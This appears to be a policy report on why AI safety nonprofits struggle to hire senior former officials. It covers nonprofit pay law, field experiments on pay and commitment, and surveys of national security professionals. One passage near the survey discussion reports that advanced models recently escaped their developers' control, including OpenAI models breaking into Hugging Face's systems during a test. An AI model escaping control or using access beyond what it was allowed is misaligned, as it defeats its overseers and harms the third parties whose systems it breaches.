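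If GovAI wanted to pay a policy head $250,000, its board could cite salaries at other nonprofits. It might hesitate to cite Anthropic, since the IRS could argue that an AI company isn't similar to a small think tank. METR paid a member of its policy staff slightly more than $250,000 in 2024. The Brookings Institution's *2024 Form 990* (2026) lists a general counsel who earned $660,245, a president who earned $1.33 million and several senior fellows who earned between $322,210 and $520,695. Brookings is much larger than GovAI, so a careful board would give METR's figure more weight.

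The penalties for overpaying can be heavy, but boards can easily avoid them. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, a person who is paid too much owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and another 200 per cent if they don't correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can together owe 10 per cent, up to $20,000. Suppose a charity pays its director $400,000 and the IRS decides that $300,000 would have been reasonable. The director owes $25,000 and must return the extra $100,000 with interest or owe a further $200,000 in tax. The managers could owe $10,000 in total, unless they relied on the three steps or on a professional's reasoned written opinion.

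These penalties apply only to people with substantial influence over the organisation. An executive director clearly has that influence. For a head of US policy, the IRS would decide based on the facts of the job.

Nonprofits owe a separate tax of 21 per cent on an employee's pay above $1 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *IRS Announces Interpretation of the Expanded Group of Nonprofit Employees* (2026). Until recently the tax generally covered only a nonprofit's five best-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in an earlier year. Congress has extended it to all employees for tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026). The IRS plans exceptions, including one for people from a related organisation who work only limited hours for the nonprofit.

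This change hardly affects AI safety nonprofits. METR's executives together earned $1.12 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. If one person had received all of it, the tax would have been about $25,000.

The law could still lower salaries indirectly. Johnston and Johnston suggest that boards may agree on lower pay because they can't be sure what the IRS will call unreasonable, and that this might explain part of the 10 per cent loss among high earners. They also suggest that senior managers accept less in return for freedom to steer the organisation, but they can't separate the two effects with their records. Even if caution leads some boards to pay less, it can't explain a ceiling of $205,000 when other charities in the same field already pay more.

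### Shares, bonuses and short grants

A nonprofit can't give its staff shares because it has no owners to receive its profits. It can pay bonuses, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, pay that includes a capped discretionary bonus can still be presumed reasonable if the board approves it and the highest possible total would be reasonable as a salary. But DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found that nonprofits in California offered less incentive pay and lower wages than for-profit employers, and that the wage gap grew with skill. The nonprofits more often provided training and benefits, but training is worth much more to a recent graduate than to a former staff director.

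Max Schons, who interviewed senior people in AI assurance (testing and checking AI systems), thinks such offers put off experienced candidates. In *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, Schons argues that these candidates need at least two years of funding, a role that looks like a step up, and at least about half the pay they could earn elsewhere. Schons doesn't count how many candidates refused a job for these reasons, so the article is best read as an experienced interviewer's judgement.

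#### Two years of funding

Mid-career people often have families and mortgages, and their current employers work hard to keep them. Schons notes that even start-ups usually raise enough money to last 18 to 24 months, partly because good candidates would otherwise turn them down. Philanthropic grants in AI safety run for one to three years, so many nonprofits have less than that secured. Hiring also uses up part of the grant period. If a nonprofit wins a one-year grant and spends four months finding the right person, the new recruit starts with eight months of guaranteed pay.

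This probably deters career officials more than political appointees, to whom a two-year grant may look fairly normal.

Savings can make up for short grants by letting a nonprofit keep a new recruit on for a while after a grant ends. A young group that spends each grant as it arrives doesn't have that option. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, which would cover about eight months of spending if all of it were free to use.

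Funders prefer short grants because short grants let them fund more projects and stop funding the ones that fail. Schons proposes longer grants with reviews after 6 and 12 months, and compares them to focused research organisations, which receive up to five years of funding to solve one technical problem. But if a review can end the grant after 12 months, the recruit can still count on only 12 months of funding. A promise of severance pay would address this. Six months' pay at GovAI's midpoint is $93,750. If one such post in five closed early, the promise would cost an average of $18,750 per recruit, much less than the salary gap.

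#### A step up

Schons uses "a step up" to mean a better title or a larger team and budget. One sample job description in the article includes a $2 million budget, at least five staff to hire and manage, and dealings with senior leaders around the world. The role of Head of US Policy at GovAI looks similar. A congressional aide who has never managed anyone might well see such a job as a promotion, but someone who has run a federal office with a hundred staff would not. A grant can't quickly create an organisation large enough to offer that person a step up.

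#### Half the alternative

Schons derives the figure of about 50 per cent from commercial data on what companies pay. Moving from the 90th percentile of pay for a job to the 25th lowers salary by about 40 per cent, and each move to a smaller class of company lowers it by about another 10 per cent. Someone who moved from the 90th percentile at a large company to the 25th at one two classes smaller would therefore keep 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49 of the original salary. This is a fair description of how company salaries vary, but it isn't evidence of how big a cut people will accept.

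The rule's result also depends on what counts as pay. On salary alone, GovAI's midpoint passes, at 41 per cent below Anthropic's. If Anthropic's shares are worth more than $55,000 a year to the candidate, its total package exceeds $375,000 and GovAI's midpoint is less than half of that. Schons says that bonuses and shares often exceed base salary for exceptional people, which means that nonprofits are least competitive for the candidates they most want. Schons suggests raising salaries to make up for missing shares, or setting up as a public benefit company, a business with a legal commitment to a social purpose, which can issue shares. Shares in a grant-funded policy group would be nearly worthless, because nobody would expect it to make a profit.

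#### What funders give their own staff

Schons also argues that funders should take all three needs seriously in their grantees because they meet them for their own employees. The evidence on pay is mixed. Schons says that senior program officers at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, earn $250,000 to $400,000, but doesn't give a source. Coefficient Giving has advertised a program officer job at $255,500, which fits that claim. But its senior policy advisor has a base salary slightly below the top of GovAI's range, so a former official who joined Coefficient Giving to do policy work might gain little.

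Foundations outside AI can pay a good deal more. ProPublica's *Klarman Family Foundation* lists pay of $544,000 for the president, $390,000 for the chief operating officer and $350,000 for the chief program officer. These are the top jobs at a foundation with $713 million in assets, and the figures don't show what it would pay someone hired at a lower grade.

Schons is probably right about security and status too, though the argument is based on how much money funders control, not on how long their staff stay. A foundation with a large endowment can pay its employees for decades without raising more money, and few nonprofits can offer the power to give away millions. Funders also have few staff, so paying them well costs little. An extra $100,000 for each of the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers would cost $3 million to $6 million a year, while the same raise for the roughly 400 people at nonprofits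 and university centres would cost $40 million. Funders can reasonably decline to extend their own pay scale to everyone, but they could still be wrong to refuse it for a few senior posts.

### Frugal funders and even pay

The strongest evidence that low pay is partly a choice is that METR and GovAI pay policy staff very differently, even though both work under the same tax law and depend on philanthropy. Location explains only part of the difference.

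The nonprofit pay gap in Florida also changed over time. Johnston and Johnston found that moving to a nonprofit cost workers 6.5 per cent of their pay in 2005 and nothing by 2008. From 2009 to 2012, nonprofit staff earned 2 to 3 per cent more than they would have at companies. People surely didn't stop valuing charitable work in the recession, so the gap depended on employers' finances and decisions as well as on how much workers valued that work. Johnston and Johnston suspect that nonprofits used savings from better years to protect salaries, though pay cuts at companies would have had a similar effect.

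Many nonprofits also keep colleagues' pay close together. The Florida figures fit this, with small gains for low earners and losses for high earners. Sanders and Schneier defend the practice for universities and research institutions. They want universities to pay graduate students and junior researchers more, limit pay for stars, and attract people with intellectual freedom and an honest mission. They cite studies in which papers by larger teams had more influence than those by smaller ones.

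That evidence shows that collaboration helps, but not that it requires equal pay. A team can work well together when its leader earns twice as much as its youngest member. Sanders and Schneier are also responding to offers like the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly proposed to a single AI researcher, which is more than 300 times GovAI's midpoint each year. Their argument is weaker when the choice is between $190,000 and $260,000. It also applies less well to a policy director, whose contacts are personal in a way that a laboratory's discoveries usually aren't. Still, the board of a 40-person nonprofit has reason to worry that a high salary for one newcomer could lead everyone else to demand raises.

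It is unclear how hard AI safety funders press their grantees to keep salaries down. Schons describes funders who spread their money thinly and nonprofits that advertise demanding executive jobs with salaries at the bottom of the market, but doesn't name them. A nonprofit may also ask for too little because it fears that a large salary will make its application look wasteful. In that case the funder hasn't refused a higher salary, and may not know that the low one lost the nonprofit a good candidate.

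### What more money would change

More money would remove the part of the gap that comes from tight budgets. Raising the salary for GovAI's Head of US Policy from the midpoint of its range to $256,000 would cost $68,500 a year, about 0.6 per cent of what GovAI spent in 2025, plus payroll taxes and raises for existing staff. Money could also pay for a reserve or a severance promise, so that a job funded by a one-year grant offered more than a year's security. Funders could make longer grants without spending more per year, but they would have less freedom to stop funding.

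Nonprofits can make up for not offering shares by paying higher salaries, but only up to a point. If Anthropic's shares were worth half of salary, matching the whole package would take $480,000, and a small charity's board would struggle to find comparable salaries to justify it. A larger budget also wouldn't make a six-person team attractive to someone who used to run a federal office, or change the mind of a board that wants its staff to earn similar amounts. The legal limits don't need to change, because a board that documents its comparisons can already pay far more than $205,000. Higher salaries would make the jobs acceptable to qualified people who would take only a small pay cut to work on AI risk.

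## Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

An employer might worry that someone who would refuse a job at $187,500 but accept it at $256,000 cares less about the work. They might leave for a company after a year, or argue half-heartedly for policies they don't believe in. If so, modest salaries help groups like GovAI by screening out such people, and paying more would be a mistake even if money were plentiful.

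### The argument for low pay

The argument for low pay is that commitment is hard to observe, since every candidate for a policy job will say they care about its subject. Committed people will accept less money than others, so a low salary turns away those who came for the pay. It may also reassure colleagues, who know that everyone on the team gave something up to be there. The argument depends on the judgement that the commitment an employer gains this way is worth more than the ability it loses.

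In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) write that policymakers commonly believe higher pay attracts less committed people. When Zambia's Ministry of Health was turning informal village health work into a civil service job, its director of human resources asked the researchers whether recruits would still "be connected to the community" once they saw themselves as civil servants.

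Someone who accepts less pay isn't necessarily more committed, even if committed people do accept less. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) sets out a simple model that shows why. Let *w* be the salary, *c* the value in money that a person puts on doing the work, and *v* their best other offer. The person accepts if *w* + *c* is at least *v*, so their reservation wage is *v* − *c*. A low salary keeps people for whom *v* − *c* is small, either because *c* is large or because *v* is small, meaning nobody else wants to pay them much.

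The effect of a raise on the applicant pool depends on how market value and commitment, measured as the pay a person would give up to do the work, are related in the population. If they are unrelated, higher pay attracts abler people who are less committed on average, as the argument for low pay predicts. If market value rises by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of commitment, higher pay attracts people who are both abler and more committed, because a low salary attracts people who are neither very able nor very committed.

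### Who applies when pay goes up

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in Mexico in 2011, when the federal government was hiring 350 people to work in 167 of the country's poorest municipalities. The recruits' job was to find out what public services a community lacked and get federal programmes to provide them. The government advertised in 106 towns, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 that the researchers chose at random and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 people who turned up sat a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service.

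The higher wage attracted more able applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored about half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test, on which applicants in the low-wage towns averaged 8.5. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, though the statistical significance of that difference is borderline after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

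The evidence on applicants' past behavior is more mixed. Applicants in the high-wage towns were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, though just as likely to have volunteered. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that candidates had little reason to lie in the exam, but a questionnaire completed during a job application is still a weak measure of commitment. The study found no clear evidence that a raise of a third harmed motivation, but it didn't follow the recruits into the job.

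Among the people whom the government selected, 43 percent took the job at the lower wage and about 58 percent at the higher one. The higher wage made the most difference for unattractive posts. Among the people the government reached, acceptance of posts more than 200 kilometres from home fell to 25 percent at the lower wage but stayed around 80 percent at the higher one.

In Uganda, advertising higher pay did put off some committed people. For *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting women as part-time community health promoters. Promoters visit households in their own village, give health advice and check on pregnant women and newborns. BRAC pays them no wage, but they keep a margin on the soap, salt, cooking oil and simple medicines they sell. Their earnings vary widely, so Deserranno could advertise the same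 job truthfully in three ways. Some women read that promoters earned "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others an average of 30,000, and others "at least" 7,000.

In one experiment, 6,844 women in 231 villages saw one of these leaflets, and half of them then answered questions about the job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 47 percent of the women who saw the high figure thought that promoters did the job mainly for private reasons such as earning money, not to improve health in the village, versus about 40 percent of the comparison group.

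In the other experiment, BRAC recruited in 315 microfinance groups, each in a different village. The high figure raised the number of applicants per group from 2.2 to 3.0. Compared with the low figure, it made women who had never volunteered in health three times as likely to apply, and women who had volunteered in health 36 percent less likely. The high figure therefore deterred people whom BRAC wanted, in addition to attracting the newcomers that advocates of low pay usually worry about.

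### Who gets the job, and how they perform

An employer needs only a few good applicants, so a worse average doesn't matter if the employer can identify the good ones. An experiment in Zambia by Ashraf and colleagues shows how this can work. In 2010 the government set out to hire two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. Recruitment posters promised a career in the health service in 24 randomly chosen districts and invited people to serve their community in the other 24. Neither poster mentioned pay, and everyone hired had the same wage and promotion prospects. The recruits all learned about those prospects during a year of training together, so later differences between the two groups should come from who applied.

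The results for the 1,585 people interviewed partly supported the worry about ambition. Those who had seen the career poster had better exam results, and more of them hoped for a higher post. Their average score for commitment to the community was 2.34, against 2.51 for those who had seen the other poster, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. But the interview panels favoured people with strong exam results, and among these applicants the gap in commitment disappeared. The people the panels chose averaged 2.55 for commitment under both posters, and the career recruits still had better exam results.

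Over 18 months, the career recruits also made 94 more household visits each than the others, who averaged 319, a difference of 29 percent. In the areas where they worked, the share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points lower, from a base of 21 percent. The two groups left the job at the same rate. Ashraf told the American Economic Association that "a little bit of difference in talent" can make a huge difference to outcomes.

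Ashraf and colleagues explain the result through outside options. Able people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job probably do so because they care about it. The explanation is plausible, but rural Zambia is an odd place to test it. About 70 percent of the applicants were farmers, and over half of the people with the right schooling were out of work or in unpaid jobs, so few could have had a tempting alternative. The samples were also too small to show firmly that commitment was equal among the top applicants. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on performance.

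Ugandan recruits still differed in commitment after BRAC had chosen them. Deserranno measured this by asking new promoters to donate, in private, part of their training allowance to a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Those who had answered the high-pay leaflet gave 55 percent less than those who had answered the low-pay one. About 27 percent of all promoters dropped out within two years, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher in the high-pay group. Committed promoters visited more households and carried out more checks on mothers and babies. J-PAL reports that BRAC has since changed its recruitment guidelines to stress volunteering and play down earnings.

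Disappointment probably caused some of the dropout. Every promoter earned money on the same terms, so women who had read "up to 200,000" were the most likely to earn less than they expected. When Deserranno allowed for differences in commitment, the effect of the leaflets on dropout shrank by about 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant, so disappointment and weaker commitment may both have contributed. An AI safety nonprofit that advertises $256,000 and pays it wouldn't cause this kind of disappointment.

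### Why the results differ

Deserranno's explanation is that people infer what a job involves from its pay only when they don't know the job or the employer. BRAC was new to these villages, and its promoters both cared for the sick and sold groceries, so high pay suggested that the job was mainly selling. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were government posts with one kind of task, so people could infer little about the work from a higher wage or a promotion. The journal version, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019), gives the same explanation for why committed women stayed away.

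The size of the difference matters too. The top Ugandan figure was nearly seven times the average one, while the higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower. The middle Ugandan leaflet attracted less committed women but did not significantly deter the committed ones. The high figure also did not bring BRAC more able recruits to offset the loss of commitment, because BRAC recruited only literate members of its own microfinance groups, whose education and earnings were fairly similar.

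Some employers also had more candidates to choose from than others. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post, while BRAC's officers had two or three applicants for each. BRAC's officers favoured women with a record of helping others, but they couldn't hire those who had never applied. Only the Ugandan experiment could directly detect the loss of such applicants, because Deserranno surveyed every member of the microfinance groups, while the Mexican and Zambian researchers had data only on people who applied.

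Newer research mostly supports paying more and being open about it, though it rarely measures commitment. *Wage Information and Applicant Selection* (Balgova, Tekleselassie and colleagues, 2025) randomly showed or hid the wage on real vacancies. Showing it brought more applicants to well-paid jobs and fewer to badly paid ones, but the average quality of applicants stayed the same. In *Answering the call*, another field experiment, emails that stressed the pay for a college tutoring job nearly tripled applications, while messages about helping others or building a career had no effect. The paper suggests that students overlook worthwhile jobs because they assume those jobs pay badly.

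*Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements*, which matched German public employers' adverts with a survey of 1,863 recruiters, found instead that adverts stressing helping others went with better applications and better-qualified hires. This is a correlation, and good employers may simply write better adverts. But if wording does attract motivated people, an employer can use it without cutting pay. IZA World of Labor's *Are workers motivated by the greater good?*, a review of the wider evidence, concludes that higher pay in the public sector attracts more productive staff without reducing their intrinsic motivation.

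### Two candidates

In the model, a low offer can lose the better candidate. Suppose a think tank like GovAI is choosing between two invented candidates for a senior policy post. Ruiz, a former committee staff director, has an offer of $320,000 from an AI company. Ruiz cares a great deal about AI risk and would give up $90,000 a year to work on it, so Ruiz's reservation wage is $230,000. Kemp, a less experienced former official, has a best other offer of $190,000. Kemp is mildly interested in the subject and would give up $10,000 a year, so Kemp's reservation wage is $180,000.

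If the think tank offers $187,500, Kemp accepts and Ruiz declines. Even the top of GovAI's range, $205,000, is too low for Ruiz. The low salary excludes the candidate who would sacrifice nine times as much for the work. Both would accept $235,000, which is $47,500 more. Even if the think tank could not tell them apart and chose by coin toss, it would hire Ruiz half the time at that salary, compared with never at $187,500.

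Low pay selects for commitment better when candidates have similar outside offers. If both had other offers of $240,000, Ruiz would accept anything above $150,000 and Kemp nothing below $230,000. An offer of $187,500 would then attract only Ruiz, while $235,000 would attract both, and the think tank would have to tell them apart. In general, a low offer loses the more committed candidate when that candidate's outside offer is higher by more than the extra pay cut they would accept. In the first case, the outside offers differed by $130,000 and the acceptable pay cuts by $80,000.

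Part of the company's offer may pay for Ruiz's contacts, so $320,000 may overstate Ruiz's value to the think tank. But Ruiz would still be the more committed of the two, and the low salary was supposed to select for commitment.

### Former officials choosing between a think tank and a company

No experiment covers senior policy hires. The Mexican applicants were 27 years old on average, and only 14 percent had a job at the time. The Ugandan post took about 15 hours a week. The findings can apply to a former deputy assistant secretary only if the reasons behind them also apply to that person.

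Ashraf and colleagues give three conditions under which they would expect the Zambian result to recur. The job must have a social benefit that candidates know about, the people hiring must be able to judge ability, and ability must earn more elsewhere. Ability earns more at an AI company than at a think tank. Ashraf and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger where private employers reward ability well, as they do in Washington. A nonprofit can also judge a senior candidate's ability fairly well by asking former bosses and reading the rules or bills the candidate worked on.

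The condition about social benefit is the doubtful one. Most former officials would agree that village health visits do good, but many have never thought much about catastrophic risks from AI, and some would reject the idea. AI safety nonprofits are also new and unfamiliar to them, as BRAC was in those villages. An unusually high salary might make a candidate wonder whether the group is a front for an industry or a billionaire. But raising pay from GovAI's midpoint to $256,000 would probably deter few people, because the 37 percent raise is close to the one in Mexico and other Washington think tanks already pay their senior staff that much. A nonprofit could also tell candidates who funds it.

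A candidate like Ruiz would give up $64,000 a year, plus any shares the company offered, to take a salary of $256,000. A career executive earning $190,000 would get a raise of more than a third. The same salary would therefore test the commitment only of people with company offers. To test both, a nonprofit would have to pay each less than they could earn elsewhere.

Many people can't afford to take a low salary, however much they care. Suppose Ruiz would give up $140,000 and accept $180,000, but needs $210,000 to cover a mortgage and two sets of college fees. Ruiz would have to turn down GovAI's midpoint. A candidate with a rich spouse or a government pension could accept it with only a passing interest in the subject. Deserranno found that Ugandan women who had volunteered, or who gave more to the mosquito-net charity, tended to live in bigger houses. She suggests that wealthier women may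 have more time to volunteer or less need to care about money.

People also accept low pay because they feel guilty asking for more. Lab Manager's *Altruism Can Make Job Seekers Afraid to Negotiate Salary* reports a University of Texas study in which this guilt kept applicants from pushing for higher pay at employers with an altruistic image. An employer could easily mistake their reluctance to negotiate for dedication.

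Candidates' past actions are better evidence of commitment than the salary they will accept. In Uganda, promoters who had previously volunteered in health were about 13 percentage points less likely to drop out. For a former official, the equivalent might be writing unpaid articles on AI risk, or spending evenings on a course while still in government. This measure also favours people with spare time, but it doesn't depend on their outside offers, and an employer can check it alongside interviews and references.

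GovAI is willing to exceed its salary range for a candidate who would otherwise decline, which is one way to pay more only when it changes the candidate's decision. The Mexican government similarly called back people who had refused 3,750 pesos and offered them 5,000, and some accepted. But such offers reach only people who apply. Someone like Ruiz may see a ceiling of $205,000 and never apply, while a candidate too embarrassed to bargain may accept less than GovAI was ready to pay.

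## Where senior officials go after government

A higher salary would win over someone like Ruiz, the invented candidate who already cared a great deal about AI risk, but it would do little to attract a former official who has never thought about the subject or would be embarrassed to tell old colleagues about the job. How many senior people the nonprofits can hire therefore depends on willingness, meaning whether a person would take the job on the terms offered.

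### From a large pool to a few candidates

A candidate must have the experience the job needs, know that some people expect severe harm from advanced AI, and think those people may be right. The candidate must also be willing to work for a group publicly known for this concern and accept its pay, contract and duties. Each requirement rules out some people, so a large pool can shrink to very few. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

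| Group | Share of the previous group | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have the experience | | 5,000 |
| Know about severe AI risk | 40% | 2,000 |
| Think it is serious | 30% | 600 |
| Would join a nonprofit known for working on it | 20% | 120 |
| Would accept the pay and terms | 25% | 30 |

None of these shares is tiny, but multiplied together they leave 0.6 per cent of the pool, or 30 people. If a fifth of them were changing jobs in a given year, the whole field would have six people to recruit.

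The result depends heavily on the guesses. If each of the four shares were ten percentage points higher, 105 people would be left, and if each were ten points lower, four or five would. Any confident estimate of how many senior people are willing to work on AI risk relies on similar guesses, stated or not.

The table also implies a limit on what higher pay can do. Better pay might raise the share who accept the terms from a quarter to a half, which would raise the final number from 30 to 60. With the other shares fixed, no salary could raise it past 120. In practice the shares affect each other, since some people who are reluctant to join a controversial group would do so for enough money, and people who think the risk is serious will accept worse terms. Each share in the table therefore applies only to the people left in the row above. Multiplying shares of the whole pool would give too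 low an answer if the most worried officials are also the most willing to take a pay cut.

### Experience and knowledge of AI

The pool of people with government experience is unusually large now. Mass firings and resignations have shrunk the federal workforce by about 250,000, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Most of the people who left never held senior policy posts, but if even one in a hundred did, that would be 2,500 people, several times the total staff of the AI safety nonprofits.

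The people with AI knowledge who lost their government jobs were often new to government. Brookings found that about a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many people hired through those listings were still on probation in February 2025 and easy to dismiss. Experienced technical staff also lost their jobs, but probably fewer people had both long service and knowledge of AI than the size of the cuts suggests.

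A 2023 executive order required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, whose duties include coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a Brookings study published in October 2026, looked at 27 people who had left the post and found that the job mostly reinforces the careers people already had and seldom sends them in a new direction. Chief AI officers may therefore be weaker prospects for AI safety nonprofits than their experience suggests.

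Two recent departures fit that pattern. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, is returning to Palantir, the data and defence company where he worked before (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). He also led the council of agency AI officers (CAIO Council, *Leadership & Members*). Travis Hoppe moved from protein research into data science at the National Institutes of Health, and later became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. After 15 years in federal service, he is now chief AI officer at GroundVue (GovCIO Media, *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*).

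The Brookings finding is weak evidence about where a former staff director or deputy assistant secretary would go next. It covers only 27 officers, who were mostly responsible for getting agencies to use AI well, a very different concern from whether a future system could escape human control. Agencies also probably chose people with established careers in technology, who would have returned to them after any government post.

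If former officials tend to return to the kind of employer they had before government, recruiters should look at that earlier work as well as at their last title. A former official who came from a think tank would be a better prospect than one who came from a defence contractor, even if the second had spent more time on AI. Few of today's senior officials began at AI safety nonprofits, which barely existed ten years ago, so few would be returning to them. That could change as the field's former fellows who entered government become senior.

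### What national security professionals think about severe risk

The best evidence on officials' beliefs comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people to take the survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the US government or still did, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Those with government experience had served a median of ten years, so about half of them, perhaps 50 people, come close to this report's idea of a senior policy professional.

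The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly reports that 33 per cent of respondents expected this to happen. Most respondents (87 per cent) put the chance at 10 per cent or more, the result DiMolfetta (2026) used in the headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*.

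Respondents were less pessimistic about catastrophe. About 26 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40 per cent thought the chance was at least 5 per cent. Most thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years.

The share of officials who take severe AI risk seriously depends heavily on what a nonprofit means by it. Respondents most often worried about people using AI to do harm, for instance with biological or cyber weapons, and 72 per cent ranked this among the top three threats to national security. Only 39 per cent put the gradual loss of human agency to AI systems in their top three. A group that works on engineered pandemics could therefore expect a warmer reception from them than ControlAI, which warns of human extinction.

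Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading the world in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer both to this and to the question about the likelihood of catastrophe. Of those, 61 per cent (about 34 people, or fewer than a third of all respondents) put the risk at or above the level they would accept. Many of the other respondents thought they couldn't set a limit.

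These results almost certainly overstate concern among former officials in general. The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, paid for the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who think AI is an important policy issue.

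One can allow for some of this by assuming that nobody who ignored the invitation was worried. The 26 per cent who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe were at most 29 people, or 8 per cent of the 350 invited. This assumption is harsh, since busy people ignore surveys for many reasons. Even 8 per cent of a pool of several thousand would be hundreds of people, so disbelief alone can't explain why so few senior people work at the nonprofits.

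Concern may also have grown since the summer. Tkeshelashvili noted that the recent incidents in which advanced models escaped their developers' control all happened after the survey closed. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Believing in a risk also doesn't mean wanting to work on it. The institute points out that strong support for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it. If national security professionals won't publicly call for regulation they supported in a confidential survey, even fewer will want a job that consists largely of advocating for it.

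### Officials who joined AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence over government, has tried to list the former Biden officials who now work in the AI industry. In August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior staff from the White House and other executive agencies. Their new employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

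The project searched for former officials who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, judged their seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their histories against biographies and government records. It defined the AI industry broadly, including chip makers, defence firms, lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups. Many of the 98 therefore probably do work that has little to do with the policy jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI that GovAI must compete with.

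However, the searches will have missed people whose new jobs aren't public, and they left out everyone who served only under President Trump. The project also didn't look for people who had joined nonprofits, universities or law firms, so the tracker can't show whether AI companies are the usual destination. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so even if all 98 people had held one, they would make up only about 2.5 per cent of the total, though a larger share of the senior posts. But 98 people is equal to about a quarter of the combined staff of the AI safety nonprofits and university centres in late 2025.

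The project criticizes these moves. It concedes that attacks on the civil service may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay. But it argues that people with such good credentials could find other private-sector jobs, and finds it "revealing" that they chose to help AI companies protect their political power. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the same group, Dardari (2026) describes the hiring as a way to win loose regulation and lucrative contracts. This argument concerns the companies' motives, while a former official's reasons might be salary, interest in the technology or a belief that the company is where decisions about AI safety get made.

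Some of the hires of 2026 make the last of these reasons hard to dismiss. OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, a former senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball was due to start on 6 July as head of a new team, Strategic Futures. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that the team would study the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI labs, governments and society fit together. Those subjects would fit GovAI's research agenda. Someone who wants to work on AI risk can now do so on a company salary, although a company can decide what its staff publish.

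Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who had led the Carnegie Endowment, a large foreign policy think tank (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). His job includes managing Anthropic's strained relations with the US government. So AI companies are recruiting nonprofit leaders as well as government officials, including from large, long-established think tanks.

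### Officials who joined AI safety nonprofits

Some senior officials have gone to nonprofits instead. Brad Carson, a former congressman who held senior posts at the Pentagon, helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group. Morgan Plummer, another former official, is its vice president of policy, according to ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Douglass Calidas, a former Senate chief of staff, is also at ARI. Isaac Harris and Jeremy Pelter moved from government to the Frontier Security Institute, and Leigh Nolan moved to IAPS.

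That makes six people at three organisations. They are examples rather than a full count, so they can't be compared with the tracker's 98, which came from a systematic search. But they show that someone who has run a cabinet department, as Pelter did, may still choose this kind of work.

Five of the six joined groups with "innovation" or "security" in their names, and none joined one with "AI safety" in its name. Former officials may prefer an employer whose purpose they can explain to old colleagues in familiar terms. With so few cases, other explanations are equally plausible. Former officials run or helped found both ARI and the Frontier Security Institute, and people tend to hire former colleagues and join people they trust. ARI also does a lot of lobbying, which suits a former chief of staff better than writing research papers.

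### Reputation, party and the next administration

#### Effective altruism

Much of the early money and many of the early staff in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its reputation suffered in 2023, when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's largest donors, was convicted of fraud. That year journalists also reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress. Critics saw this as a billionaire's foundation buying influence over AI law.

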